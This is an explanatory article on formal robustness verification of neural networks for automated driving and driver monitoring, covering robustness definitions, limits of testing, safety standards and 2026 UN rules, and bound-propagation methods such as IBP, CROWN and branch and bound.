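# Robustness Verification of Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving and Passenger Monitoring

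## Driving networks, cabin monitors and the meaning of a robustness guarantee

Robustness verification uses mathematical proof to show that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes on examples until the function's answers are mostly right. For a network that recognises road signs, the stated set might contain every version of one stop-sign photograph, from slightly darker than the original to slightly brighter. A proof would cover all of these versions at once, most of which no camera will ever record.

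Robustness verification comes from formal verification, the older practice of proving that a program or chip design meets its specification. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, describe how researchers extended it to neural networks, and they recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses because it takes a lot of computation. Driving is an obvious candidate. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey with contributors from Bosch, Volkswagen, BMW and other firms, wrote that deep networks generally do not withstand common disturbances of their input, let alone deliberate ones. They also expected that the safety argument for a complex system would often need several kinds of safeguard. Verification is only one of these, so proving that a network is robust does not prove that the car is safe.

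### From sensor to decision

An automated car observes the road with cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each sensor produces a long list of numbers. A colour camera, for instance, produces three brightness values for every pixel. Neural networks use these numbers to estimate what is in the scene, such as a pedestrian, a red light or a lane that bends left. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some designs use fewer steps. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) studies networks that compute the steering value directly from a driving simulator's front-camera image.

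Separate networks, called cabin monitors, assess the people inside the car using a camera aimed at the driver's face or a radar that covers the seats. A driver monitor estimates whether the driver is attentive and able to take control, and an occupant monitor detects who or what is in the cabin and in what state. Their output usually leads to a chime, a warning or a request to take the wheel, and in some cars to a controlled stop if nobody reacts.

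The level of automation determines who in the cabin matters most. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference from the engineers' association SAE, lists six levels: no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). Up to Level 2 a human still drives or supervises, and at Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request, so an inattentive driver is a danger. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody needs to take over, so the people aboard matter only as passengers to protect.

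Two details of the SAE scheme matter for cabin monitors. First, the level applies to the feature that is switched on at the moment, so the same car can need a watchful driver on one stretch of road and not on the next. Second, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver in SAE's terms but is neglecting that role, and a driver monitor exists to detect this neglect.

International rules make a similar distinction. In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify MRC for ADSF-2* (2026), which records an SAE comment on guidance for automated driving systems, distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user" from features that do not. Both must aim to stop the car in a safe place once it leaves the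 conditions it was designed for. A vendor's summary, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), adds that a system with a fallback user must check that person's readiness before handing over control. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) lists a wording change to a criterion in the parallel UN Regulation on gaze towards the area relevant to driving. A network that misjudges where someone is looking could therefore affect whether the car hands over control.

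### Layers, scores and margins

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by factors called weights, adds the products (often with a constant) and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common function in verification work is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, so the trained network is an ordinary but very large formula.

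Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers and two outputs:

```
z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)        z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)       z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
y₁ = z₃                   y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄
```

In a classifier, each output is the score of one class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Let y₁ be the score for "red light" and y₂ the score for "green light". The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, so the scores are y₁ = 4 and y₂ = −9, and the network's answer is "red light". The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the light is red, the margin here is 13. With more than two classes, there is one margin for each incorrect class, and the answer is right when all the margins are positive.

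### Local robustness

The margin makes an exact definition possible. Take an input x0, such as one camera image, with correct class y. Around it, define a perturbation set S(x0), the set of altered inputs that the claim is to cover, with x0 itself among them. Write f_j(x) for the score that the network gives class j on input x. The network is locally robust at x0 if

f_y(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in S(x0) and every class j other than y.

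Much of the literature uses the perturbation set in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), where each input value (each pixel value, for an image) can increase or decrease independently by at most a small amount ε. Other sets cover changes in brightness, blur or rotation. The definition of robustness is the same for every set, but the choice of set determines how useful a proof is for real driving.

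If each input to the small network can move by up to 0.5 from (1, 0), the smallest margin in the resulting square is 3, at the corner (0.5, 0.5), so the network is locally robust there. If each input can move by up to 1, the square includes (0, 0), where both scores are zero. This tie violates the strict inequality, so the property no longer holds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the boundary between harmless and harmful ranges the maximal safe radius. In this case, the network is robust for every range below 1.

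Papers define robustness in slightly different ways. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the network's answer match its answer on the original input, whether or not that answer was correct. Under this definition, a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can count as robust if it makes the same mistake throughout the set. The definition that requires the correct class y excludes such cases and is more useful for a car.

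Local robustness is also limited to the neighbourhood of a single input. A proof for one image does not carry over to the next, taken a second later and ten metres further on. Global robustness means robustness around every possible input, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that tools for verifying it cannot handle networks as large as local tools can. Researchers commonly check the neighbourhoods of a sample of inputs and use the result to estimate the network's overall robustness.

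A steering network outputs a number, g(x), and has no classes, so it has no margin of this kind. Someone has to choose a range A of acceptable outputs, and the network is robust at x0 if g(x) lies in A for every x in S(x0). If the right command for an image is 2 degrees to the left, A might run from 1.5 to 2.5 degrees to the left. The verifier then has to show that the smallest and largest outputs over S(x0) both lie in A.

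The problem itself sets a classifier's threshold at zero, but a steering tolerance is an engineering judgement, and a generous tolerance makes the proof easier. In an example from Parameshwaran and Wang, every image of a left turn must produce a negative steering value, which means steering left. Proving this rules out a swerve to the right but still permits a left turn far too sharp for the road. The same kind of specification can be used for a driver monitor that estimates gaze angle, and somebody must justify the tolerance there too.

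### Tests, attacks and proofs

Engineers can check a network's behavior on S(x0) in several ways, which provide evidence of different strength. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and counts the failures. A test with no failures shows only that the network handled those inputs correctly.

An adversarial attack searches for an input that makes the network fail. It starts from x0 and alters it, usually in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest, until the network's answer changes or time runs out. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show that turning a single pixel green in a dashboard camera image changes a network's answer from red light to green light. They grant that the example is arguably artificial, but one failing input refutes a claim of local robustness over any set that contains it. An attack that finds nothing is much less conclusive, because a better search might have found a failing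 input.

Deterministic verification covers the entire set at once, usually by computing bounds on the output that hold for every x in S(x0). If the lower bound on every margin is above zero, no attack within the set can succeed. Such a proof is called a certificate in the mathematical sense, which does not imply approval by a regulator.

Statistical guarantees are stronger than a test but weaker than a proof. If 300 inputs drawn at random from S(x0) produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the set fails. That may be enough for random sensor noise, but it could easily miss a failure caused by one bad pixel. Randomized smoothing gives a stronger statistical guarantee that covers every input in the set. However, the guarantee applies to a modified classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and there is a small chance that it is wrong because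 the random samples were misleading.

The methods can also be combined. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the annual contest between verification tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One entrant, NNV, runs a fixed number of simulations to search for a failing input before it attempts a proof. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV's option for larger networks can provide only probabilistic guarantees.

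### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Given a network, a perturbation set and a property, it returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the set. "Violated" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails. "Unknown" means that it has established neither, though readers easily mistake this for evidence against the network. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier that treats a computed lower limit of zero or less as inconclusive, then splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

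The small network shows how this happens. For inputs within 0.5 of (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ each range from 0 to 2. A crude verifier that treats the two as independent must allow for both being zero at once, which would make the margin zero, so it returns "unknown". But z₁ and z₂ are never both zero inside that square. The true minimum margin is 3, so the network is robust there, but the method is too coarse to prove it.

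A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness is harder. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* notes that the problem is NP-hard, so the running time of every known complete method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that the verifier Marabou always reached a definite answer on its networks, but these had a single layer of ten neurons. On the larger networks that researchers care about, a complete verifier often exceeds any reasonable time limit on hard cases and answers "unknown", as an incomplete one might.

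For numeric outputs, the same trade-off affects how tightly a method can bound the output. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) describes complete methods as computing the exact lowest and highest output, and incomplete methods as computing limits that are valid but wider. For larger models, these limits can become too wide to use, as when they prove only that a steering angle lies between hard left and hard right.

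"Violated" is the easiest answer to check, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample, whereas "proved" requires trusting the verifier. The competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance, so when tools disagree, they require the one that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample.

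Even a sound proof may not hold for the network deployed in a car. The proof usually treats the network as a formula over exact real numbers, while the car's chip rounds at every step, and the order of the steps can depend on the hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this difference. Some verifiers account for rounding, and Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT, from the French research centre CEA, as one of them.

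Similar labels have opposite meanings in the original papers. In the competition's format, a specification describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. Parameshwaran and Wang apply "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" to the property itself, so "satisfied" means that it holds.

To judge a network on more than one image, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly and the verifier proves robust. Suppose that a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and that the verifier proves robustness for 700 of these, finds counterexamples for 150 and reaches no result for 100. Ordinary accuracy is 95% and certified accuracy is 70%. The true share of images on which the network is both correct and robust is between 70% and 80%, and narrowing that range requires a better verifier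 or more computing time.

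## Why testing alone is not enough for safety-critical perception

Manufacturers release ordinary cars largely on the basis of tests. A test driver takes a new model through a limited number of situations. If the test driver can control the car in all of them, the manufacturer assumes that other licensed drivers can too, even in untested situations. This is reasonable because a licence is evidence of adequate eyesight and training, and most drivers also have years of experience. The tests assess only the car and assume that the driver is reliable. That assumption no longer helps when software does the driving, and neural networks have no equivalent of a driving licence as evidence of their reliability.

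The argument for certified robustness is an attempt to fill part of this gap. It has five premises:

1. Perception errors can cause serious harm.
2. Small or ordinary changes to an input can cause such errors.
3. A finite number of tests cannot exclude them.
4. A certificate excludes them for every input in a perturbation set.
5. The perturbation set contains the hazards that matter on the road.

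The last premise is the weakest, but there are serious objections to the others as well.

### How perception errors lead to crashes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

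The Board nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at her phone behind the wheel. The car's perception and the operator's supervision therefore failed at the same time, and a driver monitor is meant to catch the operator's failure.

Evidence from cars on sale is often harder to interpret. Oxford Law Blogs' *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) mentions Tesla cars that hit emergency vehicles while driver assistance was on, although the vehicles were easy to see from a distance. The article is legal commentary and does not establish whether the cameras, the software or the driver was at fault.

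One objection to the first premise is that a car rarely depends on one output from one network. The camera takes another image a fraction of a second later, radar and lidar provide independent measurements, and planning software can ignore an object that appears for only one frame. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Ghalan and colleagues verified small steering networks in a driving simulator, and when they judged each network by its worst image, they rejected some that drove without trouble.

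Redundancy across frames and sensors compensates only for brief, isolated errors. Fog or low sun can affect every image for minutes at a time, and fog also weakens lidar. In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software that processed their data failed to make good use of it. Redundancy therefore makes a single bad frame less of a concern than errors that last or that several sensors share.

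A second objection is that if regulators demanded proofs that nobody can yet produce, they might delay cars that are already safer than human drivers. According to Oxford Law Blogs, about 2,600 people die on the roads each year in Germany and 43,000 in the United States, so halving these deaths would save roughly 1,300 and 21,500 lives a year. The objection is a strong argument against requiring certification before release, but a much weaker one against using certificates where they take little computation, since they can reveal faults that engineers then repair.

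### Stickers, glare and fog

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that small changes can mislead a neural network. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the targeted classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in most photographs, from a range of distances and angles. This showed that an attack could work on a physical object as well as on a digital image. However, the researchers knew the classifier's inner workings and tested it in isolation from a car's other systems, and few people alter signs for this purpose.

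Weather and light are more common problems. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, but drivers meet these conditions every year.

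A simulator can isolate the effects of weather and lighting because the road and the camera position stay the same while these conditions change. Ghalan and colleagues trained networks only in clear conditions, then had them drive in fog, at night and in low sun. On a simulated highway, the network coped with fog but left its lane in the other two conditions. On an urban road, the network trained for that road failed in all three. Networks trained on all the conditions stayed in their lanes.

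This last result suggests training on more varied data, which is easier than proving robustness but helps only with conditions that somebody thought to include. Houben and colleagues point out that training data cannot realistically cover every situation. Even a change of camera can make a network's new inputs differ from its training data. Networks also often give highly confident answers on unfamiliar images, so confidence scores do not reliably reveal when an image is unfamiliar.

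The same observation leads to a more serious objection to certification. Houben and colleagues give a carnival and a cycling competition as examples of events that could mislead a car's network. Neither is a slightly altered ordinary street scene, so a perturbation set built around an ordinary image would not include it. Similarly, before the Tempe crash, the designers had failed to consider a type of behaviour, and a proof about brightness or blur would not have exposed that omission.

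Certification was never meant for cases like these, which the designers did not anticipate. Engineers need other methods for them, such as searching for unusual scenarios, detecting inputs that differ from the training data, and restricting where the car may drive. Certificates apply to the remaining hazards, which are everyday variations of scenes the designers did anticipate. Individual cases cannot show what share of crashes falls into each group.

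### What a clean test shows

A test without failures does provide evidence, and statistics can say how much. Suppose that a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs that it will meet in use, and that testers draw n inputs independently from the same mix. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

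```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          (since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p)
```

By the statistical rule of three, if a network processes three million test images without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one image in a million. A camera that takes ten images a second takes a million in about 28 hours of driving, so the test result still allows roughly one failure in that time.

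The rule also assumes independent, representative trials, which testers seldom have. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of footage contains far fewer independent trials than images. Test drives in a dry climate provide very little evidence of how the system performs in snow.

### Where 6.62 billion kilometres comes from

The same reasoning applies to accidents per kilometre. Ghalan and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate, based on German accident statistics, that demonstrating a safety improvement on motorways would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. In 2012 Germany had 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one per 210 million kilometres. On motorways the average was one per 662 million kilometres.

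The calculation treats accidents as independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. If the average distance between accidents is d, the probability of driving a distance s without one is e^(−s/d), which falls to 5% when s is three times d. A manufacturer whose car drives 630 million kilometres on German roads without a fatal accident could therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the car is no worse than average. But a car exactly as safe as the average would pass this test only 5% of the time. A car would have to be about 4.3 times as safe to have an even chance of passing.

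A test that allows a few accidents is less likely to fail a safe car, but it takes longer. Over 6.62 billion kilometres, ten times the average distance of 662 million kilometres per fatal accident, a car of average safety would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a car twice as safe would have five. The average car would have five or fewer in only about 7% of such tests, close to the 5% that the calculation aims for. The safer car would have five or fewer in somewhat more than half of them.

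| Fatal accidents allowed | Distance on all German roads | Distance on motorways | Safety needed for a roughly even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 million km | 2.0 billion km | 4.3 times the average |
| 5 | 2.1 billion km | 6.62 billion km | about twice the average |

A hundred cars travelling at 100 km/h, day and night, would need more than 75 years to cover 6.62 billion kilometres. The required test distance is longest on the safest roads, because fatal accidents are rarer there.

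Ghalan and colleagues mention the 5% error probability but omit that the car must be about twice as safe as today's traffic, and that even then it has only about an even chance of passing. The estimate also counts fatal accidents of whole vehicles, so it does not give an acceptable error rate for a perception network. Injuries and minor collisions are much more frequent, so a test based on them would be shorter. However, the calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, and the count would have to start again after a significant software change.

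The distance is also easier to cover than it was in 2016. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If we assume each vehicle drives 100,000 kilometres a year, together they would cover 6.62 billion kilometres in a little over eight years. However, the vehicles belong to several companies and run different software, so nobody can simply pool the results. More importantly, the public has to share the road with the cars before the evidence is available.

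RAND, a US research organisation, concluded in a report on test mileage that it may not be possible to establish the safety of autonomous vehicles with certainty, even with new testing methods. It therefore recommended regulations designed to change as the technology develops.

Engineers look for difficult situations in recorded drives, combine them systematically and recreate them in simulators, where a search program can adjust the conditions until the car does badly. This finds failures much faster than random driving, but a search that finds none may have looked in the wrong places. The rule of three cannot bound the failure rate here, because the testers no longer draw their cases at random.

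The most extreme conditions do not always produce the largest errors. In one of Ghalan and colleagues' fog tests, the sustained steering error along the route was largest at about 40% of full fog strength, so testing only at full strength would have missed the peak.

### What a certificate adds, and what it leaves to sampling

The fourth premise follows from the definition of a certificate, as long as the verifier is sound and the proof matches the software in the car. For example, a sound verifier that covered every fog strength could not have missed the peak at 40%.

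Certification removes the need to sample within each perturbation set, but engineers still have to sample scenes. Suppose they choose 3,000 photographs of stop signs at random and the verifier certifies every one. They can then conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the verifier would certify at least 99.9% of such photographs. This gives more assurance than testing each photograph at a few brightness levels, but it does not prove that the car recognises stop signs.

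The argument's fifth premise, that the perturbation set contains the hazards that matter, is often false. Researchers have tended to choose sets that are easy to compute with, such as small independent changes to every pixel. Ghalan and colleagues observe that a set of this kind large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. If the set omits fog, even a correct certificate guarantees nothing about driving in fog.

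*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review that drew on workshops with Swedish automotive experts, recommended "safety cage" architectures, which avoid the need to prove anything about the network. A simpler component monitors the network and intervenes if its output looks dangerous, much as a human driver corrects a driver-assistance system. Engineers can check this component with established methods, but it needs its own information about the road. If it relies on the same camera, fog may mislead it as well. If it has a separate sensor that is good enough to judge the scene, the car may not need the network's judgement there. Radar can sometimes support the component without making the network redundant, because it can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it. However, reading a traffic light depends on colour, and the camera has no obvious substitute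 for that task.

### What the safety standards ask for

Discussions of automotive safety engineering focus mainly on four documents. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how well a driver could control the situation, and how severe the harm would be. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and checking.

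Some of these checks make little sense for neural networks. As Borg and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 calls for engineers to inspect source code and measure how much of it their tests execute. A network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which may number in the hundreds of millions and mean nothing to a human reader. Since every image passes through the same sequence of calculations, testing a handful of images can execute nearly all of the code without revealing much about how the network handles others. The Swedish experts agreed in 2018 that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and Ghalan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it still needs adapting to accommodate machine learning.

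ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. It suits perception errors because a network that misreads a sign in fog is usually running exactly as its developers built it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety argument to AI components, and UL 4600 addresses autonomous products as a whole. According to Ghalan and colleagues, these standards are difficult to apply because they depend on engineers being able to list the ways a component can fail, which is hardest for the best-performing driving networks.

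None of the four appears to require a formal proof of a network's robustness. The software part of ISO 26262 does recommend formal verification at the higher safety levels, but as one method among several and with conventional code in mind. Ghalan and colleagues present their certificates as possible evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They say explicitly that the certificates cannot replace the safety case. A manufacturer therefore has to decide whether a proof is worth the effort, and explain to an assessor what any proof it uses covers.

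### Rules for automated driving in late 2026

The UN regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 take a similar approach. According to UN News, manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system throughout the life of the driving system and keep monitoring the driving system's performance on the road. They must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

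Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January draft of the regulations, notes that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single performance measure. A March session report on GlobalAutoRegs likewise records that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could therefore include robustness certificates in its safety case or leave them out.

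It is unclear how much weight an approval authority would give to a certificate. The UN working party has been preparing guidance on what counts as evidence, but the draft still needed restructuring before the session of 14–18 September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The UN forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it, but they were among 13 countries that voted to add the requirements to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this mutual recognition. The Korea Herald reports that neither version covers driver assistance, which includes Level 2 systems.

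As of October 2026, the new regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object to it. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will take effect in late January 2027. The secretary of the UN working party also gave January 2027 to the news agency AFP, so that date is more credible than the one from UN News, which expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

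The European Union supported the UN regulations and has had its own rules since 2022. Under its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, authorities decide whether to approve fully automated vehicles using audits of the manufacturer's safety management as well as documents and tests.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) concerns a review of how 81 existing vehicle safety standards apply to automated and other unconventional designs. In early 2026, the agency asked for comments on the draft UN regulation, partly to inform possible domestic action (NHTSA, 2026). Neither notice imposes duties on manufacturers. NHTSA also submitted a list of potential chapters for a UN working session on 6–9 October. The list, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety case and verification with advanced testing methods.

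## How a robustness guarantee is computed

Most verifiers prove local robustness by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin in the perturbation set, because finding the exact minimum is usually too slow. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If not, the verifier needs a tighter bound.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the main methods. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, with original values 0.6 and 0.4, and that each can change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. Let the margin be

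```
f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.6) − 0.45
```

On the original input, f = 1.0 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.45 = 0.35, so the network's answer is correct. The verifier has to prove that f > 0 for every permitted pair of values.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with a range and computes the range of each result:

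```
x₁ + x₂  lies in [0.8, 1.2],    so its ReLU lies in [0.8, 1.2]
x₁ − x₂  lies in [0.0, 0.4],    so its ReLU lies in [0.0, 0.4]
x₁ − 0.6 lies in [−0.1, 0.1],   so its ReLU lies in [0.0, 0.1]

f ≥ 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.15
```

This bound proves nothing, and f can never be as low as −0.15, because x₁ would have to be 0.5 in the first term and 0.7 in the other two. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives a simpler case. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the difference is always zero. The crude verifier described earlier, which treated z₁ and z₂ as independent, failed for the same reason.

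In a real network, IBP stores the centre c and half-width r of each range. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

```
new centre = W·c + b          new half-width = |W|·r
```

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation takes only about as long as one extra run of the network.

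However, the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Durand illustrates this with a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. Interval arithmetic can represent only upright boxes, so each turn requires a larger box to enclose the tilted one, and the side of the box grows by a factor of √2. After ten turns the box is 32 times too wide, although the real square has not grown. Real layers are not pure rotations, but they mix their inputs in a similar way. Durand considers the bounds too imprecise to verify networks trained in the standard way.

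### Linear bounds and CROWN

A tighter method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the example, the inputs of the first two ReLUs are never negative, so these ReLUs change nothing and can be dropped from the formula:

```
f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.6) − 0.45
  = 2x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 0.6) − 0.45
```

Most of the dependence on x₁ has cancelled out, which interval arithmetic cannot account for. The input to the remaining ReLU, z = x₁ − 0.6, lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so it can have either sign. Researchers call such a ReLU unstable. Its graph bends at zero, so no single straight line describes it exactly.

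Because f subtracts this ReLU, a lower bound on f requires an upper bound on the ReLU. The graph of ReLU bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies on or above it. At z = −0.1 the ReLU is 0, and at z = 0.1 it is 0.1. The line through these points has slope 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which gives

```
ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5(z + 0.1) = 0.5z + 0.05
```

For an input range [l, u] that includes zero, the same argument gives the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Putting the line for z into f yields

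```
f ≥ 2x₂ − (0.5(x₁ − 0.6) + 0.05) − 0.45
  = 2x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.2
```

This expression is smallest when x₂ = 0.3 and x₁ = 0.7, where it equals 0.6 − 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.05. The margin is therefore positive everywhere in the set, which proves the property. The bound is exact here because f itself equals 0.05 at that corner. In larger networks, a gap usually remains between the bound and the true minimum.

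*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which automates this calculation. CROWN starts from the margin and works back through the layers. At each unstable ReLU, it substitutes an upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is negative and a lower line if it is positive. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, this is 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.05, as before.

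CROWN needs a range for the input of every ReLU to draw these lines, so it first applies the same procedure to all the earlier layers. For m layers of n neurons each, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³. Doubling the width therefore makes the calculation take about eight times as long, far less than under exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which need different lines.

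CROWN's guarantees covered only small changes to an image. For a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, it certified changes of up to 0.00169 in each pixel value on average. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half a step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee also ruled out misclassification as only one randomly chosen wrong class per image.

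### Better slopes and case splits

The upper line for an unstable ReLU has an obvious best choice, but the lower line does not. Any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z). A second example shows why the choice matters. On the same range, [−0.1, 0.1], let

```
g = ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.03
```

The true minimum of g is 0.03, at z = 0. Replacing ReLU(z) with az gives the lower bound g ≥ (a − 0.5)z + 0.03, whose smallest value on the range is 0.03 − 0.1·|a − 0.5|. A fixed slope of a = 0 gives −0.02, which is inconclusive, while a = 0.5 gives 0.03 and proves that g is positive.

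CROWN sets the slope to 1 if the range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, the slope is 1 and the bound is again −0.02. The line that fits the ReLU most closely does not always give the best bound on the final output, because that bound also depends on the rest of the network.

α-CROWN (alpha-CROWN) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and searches for values that raise the bound. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the slopes in the direction that improves the bound fastest. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any moment without endangering soundness.

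Splitting the problem at z = 0 also tightens the bound. If z ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z and g = 0.5z + 0.03. If z ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0 and g = −0.5z + 0.03. Each expression is at least 0.03 on its half of the range, so g is at least 0.03 on the whole range. The ReLU needs no approximation here because it is a straight line in each half.

Branch and bound repeats this idea:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole set. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
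2. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into a case where its input is at least zero and a case where it is at most zero.
3. Compute a bound for each case, and drop every case whose bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

If the verifier splits every unstable ReLU, the network is linear within each case and the verifier can find the exact minimum. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. Splitting the right ReLU first can greatly reduce the computation.

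In step 3 of the example, the verifier can shorten the input's range because z depends on only one input. In a deep network, z usually depends on thousands of pixels, and the condition z ≥ 0 does not correspond to a shorter range for any one of them. If the verifier ignores the condition, it minimises 0.5z + 0.03 over all of [−0.1, 0.1] and gets −0.02, so the split does not help.

β-CROWN (beta-CROWN) solves this by subtracting βz, where β is any number that is not negative. Since z ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so the minimum is still a valid lower bound on g. With β = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound becomes 0.03. For the case z ≤ 0, β-CROWN adds βz instead. The program searches for good values of β in the same way as for good slopes, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

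The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, it adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values.

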